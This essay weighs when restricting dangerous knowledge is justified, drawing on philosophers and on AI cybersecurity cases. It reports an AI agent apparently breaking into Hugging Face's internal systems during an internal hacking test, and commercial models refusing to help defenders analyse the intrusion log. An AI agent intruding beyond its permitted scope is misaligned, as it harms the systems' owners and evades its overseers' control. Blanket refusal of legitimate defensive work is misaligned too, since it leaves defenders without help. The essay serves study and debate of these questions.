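# Can controlling access to dangerous knowledge be justified? The dilemma in AI safety and security research

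## What is the dilemma about dangerous knowledge?

Some true information helps people do serious harm, and much of it also helps others prevent that harm. Governments, scientists, software companies and AI developers have all tried to control access to it, for instance by classifying documents or withholding papers. Whether they are right to do so is an old question in nuclear physics and biology. It has recently become a practical question in computer security, because security staff now ask AI models many of their questions, and developers have to decide in advance which ones the models will answer.

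In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI agent, a model set up to take actions on its own, had broken into its internal systems. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's security staff asked leading commercial AI models to analyze. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands and working attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

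*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reduces the difficulty to one question, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism is what keeps malicious software on a computer after a restart. Anyone who wants to remove the software has to ask this question, and someone who wants to write similar software may ask it in the same words. The developer of a model therefore risks helping an attacker if the model answers and leaving a defender uninformed during an attack if it refuses.

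Here, an "attacker" is anyone who would use the knowledge to do harm, and a "defender" is anyone who would use it to prevent or limit that harm. The attacker can be someone unexpected. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had driven the intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI said the agent was its own models, running in an internal test of their hacking ability.

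The same break-in illustrates some basic terms in computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can abuse. Hugging Face had two, both in the part of its system that processes datasets. An exploit is a working method of abusing a vulnerability, in this case a dataset designed to run the intruder's code when it was processed. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, and here it closed both routes. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its maker can no longer control its use. The commercial models run on their providers' computers, so a provider can add a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that detects and blocks requests or answers it rates as dangerous. Training can also make the model itself decline. Blocks by the classifier and declines by the model both count as refusals, and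 a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around them.

### The dual-use problem

Dangerous knowledge is true information or skill that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Knowledge is dual-use when people can turn it both to benefit and to serious harm, and most dangerous knowledge is of this kind. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, sets out when this becomes a real quandary. Three things have to be true:

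- Someone is considering a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or to spread existing knowledge.
- The knowledge has both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses.
- The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether that person may go ahead.

The last condition excludes most knowledge that could be misused. Almost any piece of chemistry has some bad use, but most of it poses no hard choice. The formulation is also usefully broad, covering journal editors, funders and governments as well as scientists, and general policies as well as single experiments. An AI developer writing a rule about malware questions is setting a policy on the spread of existing knowledge, so the rule can raise the problem even though the developer has discovered nothing.

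Policymakers began to take the problem seriously in biology in 2001, because of an experiment that *Dual-use decision making* describes. Australian scientists engineered a strain of the mousepox virus that killed every mouse without prior immunity, every vaccinated mouse and 60% of the mice bred to resist the disease. The work might have helped control plagues of rodents. But mousepox is closely related to smallpox, and a method that defeats a vaccine in mice might also work with smallpox. Until then, security policy had concentrated on materials and technologies, for example through export controls. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces how the worry then moved to research itself, with an influential American report of 2004 as the landmark.

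The US government's biosecurity advisory board later tried to define which research deserves special attention. Its definition, reproduced in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, covers life-sciences work reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could "directly" misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes most of biology. Reviewers applying the definition must still predict how findings might be misused, which *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* acknowledges is hard without extraordinary insight into the plans of the people who would misuse them.

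Two further distinctions affect how bad the dilemma is in a given case. The first is between capability, the power to do something, and understanding, a grasp of how it works or how to stop it. People can have the capability without much understanding. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes a process of "deskilling", in which finished software and manuals let people use methods they could never have built. For example, a program called FakeApp let anyone make a deepfake (a convincing fake video) with no knowledge of machine learning. The paper ranks what researchers can release by how much it gives the user, from a bare idea to a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and finally a ready-made product. The further along this scale a release falls, the less skill an attacker needs.

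If researchers could always separate understanding from capability, they could publish the understanding and restrict access to the capability, and little of the dilemma would remain. They could not do this in the Hugging Face case, because the defenders needed an explanation of the exploit code itself.

The other distinction is between the total harm that some knowledge makes possible and its marginal harm, which is the harm that release adds to what attackers could already do and can be much smaller. OpenAI initially held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of cheap disinformation, but Hagendorff notes that freely accessible websites were then offering a simplified version of much the same service. In the Hugging Face case, anyone with the hardware could have got an analysis from GLM-5.2, so a commercial model that gave the same analysis would have added little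 to what attackers had. By the same reasoning, the refusal did less harm than it first seems to have done, because the defenders also got their answer elsewhere.

### Information hazards

The standard term for this phenomenon, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately excludes false information, though it can also do damage.

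Dangerous information can take several forms. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, create a data hazard. A general idea creates an idea hazard if a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes just showing that something is possible helps. The least obvious form is the attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. Someone who wants to do damage has an enormous number of possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, and a discussion of the best ones saves a long search. Discussing information that is already on the internet can therefore still add to the harm. Defenders create some of this hazard themselves, because the better they identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices an attempt at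 concealment may infer that the secret is worth having.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by how the harm comes about, and the important division is whether it requires a hostile user. In an enemy hazard, an opponent learns something that makes them stronger and so a greater threat. Many other hazards involve no hostile user. A dying mother who learns that her son has been killed at war spends her last days in despair. Accurate news that corruption is widespread can persuade honest people that honesty is foolish, and so make corruption worse (Bostrom calls this a norm hazard). A trivial example is being told the result of a football match before watching it.

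The dilemma between attackers and defenders covers what Bostrom calls enemy hazards, as well as the development hazards that involve misuse. It doesn't cover the mother's letter or the football score. Enemy hazards belong to a particular existing rivalry. Development hazards come from technologies that a wide range of individuals, groups or states could easily abuse, or that are likely to cause severe accidents. A virus recipe that any of a thousand strangers might use is therefore a development hazard, even though it needs a hostile user to do damage.

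Dangerous knowledge differs from knowledge that authorities forbid as heretical or offensive. Hagendorff separates three grounds for forbidding knowledge: its nature, a mostly religious ground; the methods needed to obtain it, such as cruel experiments on people; and the consequences of making it available. Only the consequences bear on dangerous knowledge. Bostrom remarks that a creationist who wants evolution out of schools believes it is false, and so is not trying to hide a truth. Someone who withholds a virus recipe, by contrast, does so because the recipe works.

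The distinction is not always clear in practice. In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang reported that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and the study drew heavy criticism. Besides any offence it gave, the study raised an ordinary dual-use problem, because a government might use the method to persecute people. According to Hagendorff, the two researchers argued that not publishing would deprive people of the chance to protect themselves.

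### Ways of controlling knowledge

People who decide that some knowledge is too dangerous to spread freely have several options, which can be ranked roughly from strongest to weakest by how much each leaves for an attacker to find.

1. Not doing the research. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms, and the fear is that immune systems would fail to recognise it. No such organism exists, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts its possible creation ten to thirty years away. A group of 38 scientists has raised the alarm, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, and Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes a push to ban or heavily restrict the research.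 Even here, where agreement is wide, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds prevention harder than one might think. Mirror molecules may yield better medicines, so somebody has to decide where useful chemistry should stop.

2. Keeping a result secret. States do this with the blueprints of thermonuclear weapons.

3. Publishing without the details. In March 2026 Google announced a much cheaper way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies, needing about a twentieth of the hardware of earlier estimates. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that Google withheld the designs and published a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that lets outsiders check that a solution exists without seeing it.

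4. Delaying. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, from 124 million parameters up to the full model, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. Computer security has its own form of delay in coordinated disclosure, where the finder of a vulnerability tells the maker first and the public later, usually by a deadline.

5. Limiting access to verified people, or selective access. While the full GPT-2 was still unreleased, OpenAI worked with partner universities that studied how the model might be misused and how easily its text took readers in.

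6. Keeping a model from learning something. A developer can leave certain virology papers out of the training text, or try to remove an ability afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable "unlearning" of dangerous capabilities among the methods that researchers still need to develop.

7. Having the model refuse, as the commercial models did with Hugging Face's log. The knowledge is still in the model, and a good enough jailbreak may bring it out.

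The ranking is only approximate, since a refusal that holds will stop more people than a secret that leaks. Doing nothing is another option, and Bostrom thinks it is the best response to an information hazard in many cases, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm.

The options also differ in how reversible they are. Withholding can usually be undone later. A government can declassify a document, and a laboratory can run an experiment it declined the year before, though the weakness of abstaining is that a rival laboratory can run it too. The provider of a commercial model can loosen or tighten its refusals at any time. Release is mostly irreversible, because a provider can close a verified user's account but the user keeps what they learned. Open-weight models are the clearest case. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says they have "no undo button", and the *Singapore Consensus*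 adds that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Refusals are therefore a much weaker control in models that anyone can download, so it matters more to keep dangerous knowledge out of those models during training.

Publishing a result without its details is only partly reversible. Google could still release its designs after March, but it could not withdraw the news that they existed. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), a co-author's account, reports that within about two months André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, had published a construction that needed similar resources and was slightly better on one measure. Schrottenloher had read the team's earlier papers, one of which already contained the key trick for multiplying numbers efficiently, so the episode is weak evidence about how long a wholly new idea would stay hidden. Gidney still expects such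 secrets not to last, because the announcement attracts people to the problem and because knowing that a solution exists is often a large part of finding it. Gidney now favours publishing openly.

All else equal, researchers who doubt whether a finding is safe to publish have a reason to withhold it, because they can release it later but can't make it secret again once it is out. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an intruder steals the data on a company's servers while its staff are still looking for an AI model whose filter lets it analyze the server log, a more permissive filter the following month comes too late to help them.

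## What could justify restricting knowledge at all?

Most writers presume that people may investigate and publish what they like, so anyone who wants to restrict knowledge has to give a reason. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, start from this presumption but defend censorship in some cases. How strong the reason for a restriction must be depends on why inquiry should be free. Philosophers appeal to the value of truth, the autonomy of inquirers, the needs of democracy and the benefits of science. Some of these grounds protect an opinion far better than they protect working instructions for making a virus.

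### Why inquiry should be free

The best-known argument from truth is John Stuart Mill's, in *On Liberty* (1859). People who silence an opinion may be silencing a true one, and they can rule this out only by assuming they are infallible. Even a false opinion often contains some truth, which comes out only when people debate opposing opinions. And if nobody contests a wholly true doctrine, people come to hold it as a prejudice.

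The possibility that a virus recipe is true is no objection to withholding it. The argument still has some force, though, because the people withholding the recipe may be wrong about how dangerous it is, and secrecy makes it harder for others to correct them. Other scientists also can't check a result without the methods behind it. A group of journal editors made this point in a joint statement in 2003, adding that strong defences also depend on independently verified results. Miller and Selgelid propose letting people with security clearance do the checking. This would preserve some verification, but a few cleared laboratories will probably miss errors that a whole field would catch.

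Some scientists go further and hold that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, whatever people do with it. Douglas replies that knowledge can have this kind of value without overriding everything else. If it did, societies ought to spend vastly more on science and fund hospitals and schools only as far as they help science, which hardly anyone believes.

The argument from autonomy concerns the inquirer more than the result. The Raven's *Why Academic Freedom Matters* finds it in Mill: people need free speech to maintain their values rationally and act on them. Miller and Selgelid make a related argument that inquiry means seeking the truth by reasoning with other people, that the freedom to do so is a human right, and that universities exist to embody it. On either version, people must be free to question and criticise, including to criticise a restriction. It is much less clear that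 anyone needs the assembly instructions for a pathogen to reason about how to live. Miller and Selgelid also think the right to free inquiry can give way to other rights, above all the right to life.

In *Scientific freedom*, Wilholt (2010) reconstructs an argument from democracy. Citizens rely on science to form their political preferences, so scientists must produce it independently of the major political powers. For example, a government that could suppress findings about the safety of its reactors would choose what voters know about its performance. But voters mainly need to know that a danger exists and how large it is. They can decide whether to ban mirror bacteria without seeing a protocol for making them, although a critic trying to show that an official assurance is false may need more detail than officials want to release.

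Wilholt also reconstructs an argument from efficiency, in which science is a collective effort that works well only if researchers are free. The familiar examples are discoveries with unforeseen benefits. Experiments in breeding fruit flies eventually led to medical genetics, and Marie Curie pointed out that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. Unlike the other grounds, this one clearly covers working instructions, because other researchers build on methods, sometimes to develop defenses. It is therefore the most serious obstacle to restriction. But because the argument rests on the benefits of free research, greater harms can outweigh it.

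The historical record also supports openness less clearly than its defenders suggest. Miller and Selgelid note that nuclear physics advanced despite decades of censorship, and that science-based industries advance while keeping trade secrets. However, nuclear physics drew on the openly published work of Einstein and others, and it might have advanced faster without the censorship. So progress doesn't require complete openness, but nobody knows how much secrecy has slowed it.

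### Opinions and working instructions

Mill thought that the circumstances in which someone expresses an opinion can justify punishing them for it. In his example, people should be free to print in a newspaper that corn-dealers starve the poor. But if someone says the same thing to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or hands it round the mob on a placard, Mill thought punishment may be just, because the words then instigate a crime.

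Working instructions resemble the speech to the mob because they too contribute to an act. Withholding them would preserve most of what truth, autonomy and democracy require, since people could still argue that the research was reckless or that the government was exaggerating the danger. The comparison is imperfect, though. The speaker outside the house urges people to attack, while a scientist who publishes a method may not be urging anyone to do anything. The speech is also dangerous only in front of the mob, whereas instructions are just as useful to someone who reads them at home, so policing the mob while leaving the press alone would not reduce the danger they pose.

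Mill's discussion of poisons fits better. People buy poisons for innocent and useful purposes as well as for murder, and a rule that hinders murderers hinders everyone else. Mill would ban poisons if murder were their only use. Because they have other uses, he rejects even a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, which would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate purposes. *On Liberty* instead recommends a warning label and a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, sometimes with a third person present. This would barely hinder honest buyers but would make murderers much more likely to be detected.

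The register is a forerunner of selective access, but it works by making it likely that police will catch the criminal afterwards. That may be adequate for arsenic, but it is much less useful against an attacker who expects to die, or where one crime could kill millions. Someone who buys knowledge can also pass it on while keeping it, and nobody records the second transfer.

### Harm to others

The simplest case for restriction applies Mill's harm principle, under which society may interfere with what people do only to prevent harm to others. Publishing some knowledge risks serious harm to others, so society may interfere with its publication.

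This argument shows only that restriction is a legitimate option. Mill says explicitly that harm to others doesn't always justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but nobody should prevent that. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that interfering would do more good than leaving people alone.

One could also object that scientists who publish a method aren't responsible for the harm, because an attacker has to choose to use it. Douglas answers by comparing scientists with arms manufacturers and with firms whose cleaning products can be turned into illegal drugs. These firms neither intend nor directly commit the misuse. This may weaken their obligation to think about it, but most people would still say that they should consider who is likely to buy their products. If so, it's hard to see why scientists should be exempt. But the comparison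 establishes only a duty to consider misuse. Douglas points out that someone could consistently want the state to leave scientists alone and still think that scientists should sometimes hold back.

### Weighing harms against benefits

Miller and Selgelid provide the missing premise by weighing consequences. In their crude version, the danger of a piece of research is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, and this must be set against the intended benefits. To estimate the danger, they rely on biologists to judge whether the work might produce a dangerous pathogen, security specialists to judge whether anyone would use it as a weapon, and public health specialists to judge what an attack would do.

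Only the increase in risk that publication causes should count against it. Suppose that publishing a paper raises the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in a thousand. The expected death toll is 1,000, and the paper's benefits would have to be very large to justify publishing it. If the increase is instead one in a hundred thousand, the expected toll is ten, and a modest medical benefit could outweigh it. Probably no expert can reliably tell these two cases apart.

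Miller and Selgelid accept much of this criticism. They doubt that anyone could have predicted that work on a mouse contraceptive would suggest how to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Attackers and defenders also react to each other, so a probability that was right last year may be wrong now. And they acknowledge the objection that adding up lives gives too little weight to rights. Their case for censorship rests mostly on an extreme example, in which a researcher discovers a simple method of turning some microbe into an untreatable one that spreads and kills like smallpox. They would restrict the finding at least until a vaccine or treatment was widely available, but share it confidentially with scientists who could develop one. No precise probability is necessary here, because a large part of humanity could die if the method were published and anyone chose to use it.

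Most findings are less clear-cut, and Miller and Selgelid suggest sorting them by how directly an attacker could use them. An attacker who had the smallpox virus could apply the technique in the mousepox paper to it directly. By contrast, researchers have shown how to make viruses carry antibodies that suppress immune responses, originally to stop patients rejecting transplants, but turning this into a weapon would take a lot more research. Only the directly usable findings might need censoring. Leaving out the methods will sometimes be enough, but not when the general idea matters most and any skilled reader could work out the methods.

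They also warn against treating every case as a choice between freedom and security. Sometimes there are better options, such as publishing a finding in a form that outsiders can't replicate, or spending more on locks and safety equipment, which doesn't restrict scientific freedom.

### Kitcher's argument against an unlimited right

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), argues against the idea that free inquiry has no moral limits. In his comic example, research would reveal how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish so that they exploded with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Even people who want to keep morality and politics out of science may admit that scientists should not do this research. One such case is enough to show that the right to free inquiry has limits, but it settles little about ordinary research, whose consequences are much harder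 to foresee.

Kitcher's main argument is about a less obvious kind of harm. Imagine a society that once believed some disadvantaged group to be naturally unfit for certain positions, and in which the belief survives in private. Scientists propose to investigate whether it is true. The argument needs five conditions:

- (a) Evidence for the belief would revive it, while evidence against it would do little to remove what is left of it.
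- (b) A revival would make the group's lives worse, and the group would gain nothing notable from the research otherwise.
- (c) People consistently overestimate the support for the belief.
- (d) The research will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful judge would put the probability of the belief at about 0.5.
- (e) The bias is strong enough that most people would treat this inconclusive evidence as near certainty.

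When all five hold, the group can expect only losses. Kitcher adds the premise that people should not do what they can expect to harm those already worst off, and concludes that scientists should not do the research. He rejects appeals to a right to inquire because he thinks nobody has a right to a freedom that unfairly burdens the disadvantaged.

The first two conditions are empirical claims about society, and Kitcher concedes that establishing them would take much sociological work. The other three rest on a long history of claims about natural inequality that many people accepted until critics found the evidence was poor. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) argues that some of his key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* contrasts Kitcher with the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks free criticism lets a scientific community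 overcome its biases. If Longino is right, the remedy for condition (c) is more discussion.

Kitcher does not want a ban, because it would persuade people that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth and let the banned researchers present themselves as heirs of Galileo. In his 2001 book, he doubts even that public funds should be withdrawn, although Mercer, in *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, reports that Kitcher's 1997 paper and 2011 book call on universities to actively discourage such research.

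Only part of this applies to dangerous knowledge. Conditions (c) to (e) are about people misreading weak evidence, but instructions for making a virus can do damage even when people read them correctly. The distinction between "scientists should not do this" and "someone should stop them" is still useful, because a ban has its own effects, which can be worse than those of the research.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

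Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) covers technology as a whole. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it has been drawn.

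The main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it turned out that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city, and some people would have.

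Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough out of what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which still holds today, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

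Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems fair, because the record so far is some evidence that black balls are rare, but weak evidence about technologies unlike any yet invented. The order of discoveries also matters. A vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection against it, so delaying a dangerous discovery until then may bring large benefits.

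The hypothesis gives more reason to worry than to keep secrets. In Bostrom's own story, secrecy fails. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. If the government shuts the physics departments, the excluded physicists wonder what the secret is, and some work it out. Spies and careless employees leak it, and scientists abroad discover it independently. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against inventions of this type would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that such inventions are possible but denies that worldwide state surveillance would help. Bostrom also lists narrower measures that give partial protection, such as background checks in some laboratories, and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine.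 These measures restrict equipment and access more than knowledge.

### Objections to any restriction

Some critics think restriction is futile. Ian Ramshaw, one of the scientists behind the mousepox experiment, has argued that enough dangerous biology is already in print for anyone determined to cause devastation. Miller and Selgelid reply that the next discovery may be worse than anything in print, and that attackers may not have noticed the significance of what has already been published. A book that collected the scattered papers and explained their use as weapons would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

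A different version of the objection is that if one scientist holds back, another will soon publish the same thing. Douglas has three replies. A few scientists can sometimes delay a field by months or years, as they did when they paused some bird flu research, and this may be long enough to prepare a defence. Short delays can also add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. And a scientist may have a reason not to join a group that is doing wrong even if their own contribution makes no difference, just as people may have a reason to limit their own carbon emissions. The last reply might persuade an individual scientist, but it can't justify imposing a restriction on others, because a restriction that makes no difference doesn't protect anyone. This objection is strong against permanent secrecy but fairly weak when defenders use the delay to prepare.

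The danger of abuse is harder to answer. Mill warned that governments misuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Miller and Selgelid cite the treatment of Galileo and the Soviet state's support for Trofim Lysenko's false biology. A defender of restriction could say that these cases are different because the authorities were mostly protecting a doctrine. That reply is less convincing for the American censorship of penicillin research during the Second World War, which restricted medical knowledge on security grounds to deprive the Germans of a new medicine.

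The usual safeguard is to demand clear rules. Kinzelbach explains in *The Freedom of Science and Academic Freedom* that limits on freedom of science are generally permissible only when prescribed by law, for example to protect national security or other people's rights. American scientists resisted a proposed category of "sensitive" information partly because nobody could predict what it would cover, and researchers might have avoided whole subjects to be safe.

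Ignorance is also a harm in itself. Mill says of warning labels on poisons that a buyer can't wish not to know that the thing is poisonous. The same goes for people who live near a laboratory or depend on a weak cipher, so it is much harder to justify hiding that a danger exists than hiding how to exploit it. Miller and Selgelid add that scientists gain status by publishing, so restricting it may slow science unless they get some other reward, such as money or medals. The loss is larger if the research would also have produced defences, and a critic can argue that secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers.

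### Who has to prove what

Miller and Selgelid put the burden of proof on the censor, who has to show a high risk that terrorists would misuse a particular result, not just that they might misuse biology. The result might, for instance, involve a pathogen that is virulent, easily transmitted and easy to turn into a weapon. Kitcher likewise gives free inquiry the benefit of any doubt. Douglas's argument that scientists can't simply ignore how people will use their work is compatible with this burden, though it may seem to reverse it. Scientists can have a duty to think about misuse even if anyone who wants to overrule them has to prove the case. Wilholt holds that an appeal to scientific freedom should open a public debate about the aims of science and never close it.

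When the possible harm is catastrophic, it makes sense to act on a lower probability. With ordinary crimes, a society can wait for proof, punish the offender and amend the rules, but it may have no chance to learn from a first misuse that could kill millions of people. By this reasoning, though, a large enough imagined disaster would justify banning almost anything, since nobody can show that its probability is zero. Douglas describes two kinds of evidence that would keep worry about catastrophe within bounds: a clear mechanism by which someone could make a weapon from the knowledge, and signs that some group wants to. Requiring signs of intent may be too strict for a weapon that one unknown person could build, but it seems a censor should at least have to show a mechanism.

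The size of a disaster also doesn't make a restriction more likely to work. In Bostrom's story, the danger is as great as it could be and secrecy still fails. When the possible disaster is large, a censor may need less proof that an attack will happen, but still has to show that withholding the knowledge would make it less likely. And if withholding a finding could delay a vaccine during a pandemic, both secrecy and publication risk catastrophe, so caution alone doesn't favour secrecy.

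### Conditions for a justified restriction

Most of these philosophers could probably accept something like the following conditions, though none of them gives this exact list.

1. Release would add real harm. The danger has to come from this particular piece of knowledge, by a mechanism that someone can describe, and go beyond what attackers can already do. The refusals to Hugging Face look weak on this condition, since an open-weight model could do the same analysis.

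2. The restriction would work. It doesn't have to stop everyone forever, but it has to stop enough attackers, or delay them long enough, to reduce the expected harm.

3. No milder measure would do. Mill preferred a register of poison sales to a compulsory certificate for this reason. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* applies a similar test to the research itself, where scientists should consider whether another approach would give similar benefits with less risk.

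4. The harm prevented is greater than the harm done, including lost research, weaker defences and the chilling of nearby subjects.

5. Someone with a legitimate claim to decide makes the decision, under rules that other people can know and challenge.

6. The restriction has an end date or a regular review. In Miller and Selgelid's smallpox example, the natural time to reconsider is when a vaccine or treatment becomes widely available.

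They would still disagree about how to apply the list. Kitcher counts damage to the standing and self-respect of disadvantaged people as a harm that can make research wrong, while a defender of free inquiry might count only physical harm. Someone who treats inquiry as a right will not override it for a small net benefit, whereas a strict consequentialist will accept any net benefit as enough. Mill and Bostrom are also far apart on policing, since Mill worried about the abuse of preventive powers much weaker than the surveillance Bostrom thinks a general defence would require.

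Miller and Selgelid themselves find it unclear who should have the final say. Scientists understand the research, but many of them know little about weapons or how their results could be misused, and Mill worried about governments' record. Deciding when a restriction should end is also difficult. Bostrom allows that for some technologies no protection may ever be possible, and nuclear weapons may be one of them. A restriction on knowledge of such a technology could come up for review every year and never meet the condition for lifting it.

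## Does withholding a dangerous capability also withhold the defence?

Many people who work in computer security think that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. If they are right, a restriction fails on its own terms, because it increases the harm that its supporters want to prevent. Their argument has five steps:

1. To defend against an attack, people need to understand it.
2. They get this understanding by having the capability to attack, or by studying it.
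3. So withholding the capability weakens the defence.
4. Attackers will get the capability anyway.
5. So withholding it does more harm than good.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that restricting closed AI models that can find and exploit software flaws mostly affects defenders. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, whose providers watch for abuse and block it. They can use open-weight models instead, which Saxe says are only a few months behind the best closed ones and can be made more useful to attackers by removing their safety training. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available but keep monitoring them for abuse. Saxe also wants American labs to release stronger open-weight models,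 which nobody can monitor in this way. Saxe concedes that this could make attackers more capable, but argues that relying on models under Chinese control would be a much greater risk.

Steps 3 and 4 don't establish step 5 by themselves, because "attackers will get it anyway" could mean that every criminal will have the capability next week, or that one government will have it in ten years. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that such models were only months away. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited time to get advanced AI to defenders before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Someone who believes in this window can accept that attackers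 will catch up and still want to withhold a capability from them for a few months.

Saxe thinks a delay would achieve little, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. He adds that AI tools for tricking people have been widely available for a few years but haven't transformed what attackers do. This is some evidence that release adds little harm. But if attackers are slow to use the tools they already have, defenders are also in less danger while they wait for access.

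Anthropic's Project Glasswing now provides direct evidence on step 3. Launched in April 2026, it gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than any public one at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The offensive capability helped defenders find weaknesses in their own products.

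It is less clear how much safer this made anyone. The share of these firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change, so much of the fall may reflect the larger number of disclosures. Mosk also couldn't observe whether customers installed the patches, and Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random. Most importantly, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public at the time. The study therefore supports step 3 but not step 5, because it measures what defenders gain from a capability that attackers mostly lack.

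### What defenders need to know

"Understanding an attack" covers several different needs, which the first two steps treat as one. Some defenders need only a warning that a danger exists, while others need a way to recognise an attack, a way to test a fix or the full method. Withholding therefore hinders some defenders more than others, depending on which of these they need.

A warning is often enough for consumers to protect themselves. When Victorian writers exposed how London milk sellers adulterated their milk, some people feared that others would learn the trick. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), called this a vain fear because milkmen already knew how to do it. They used the example to defend publishing methods of attack, but buyers needed to know very little about the method, only that milk might be adulterated and that they should look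 at it more carefully.

A finished fix can also protect people who know nothing about the attack. The US government adopted a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the cipher's designers at IBM, including Coppersmith, had known since 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Mixing the same secret key into both messages doesn't change the difference between them, so the attacker can predict how that difference will probably change from one stage of the cipher to the next. Pairs that fit the prediction give clues to the key.

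IBM's team chose the internal tables of the DES cipher to make differential cryptanalysis impractical. An attacker would need the target machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing. The government published the whole cipher, but IBM kept the attack and the reasons for the design secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency. It did so because the attack worked against many other ciphers. A bank that used DES was protected even if nobody there had heard of the attack.

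People designing other ciphers got no such protection. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL. Outside researchers broke one version in 1988, using some of the same ideas, and a newer version in 1990. NTT might have avoided the weakness if its designers had known the method. The secrecy also made many people suspect that DES contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let its makers read messages. A finished fix is therefore enough for users who trust its supplier, but it doesn't help people who have to check it or build the next defence.

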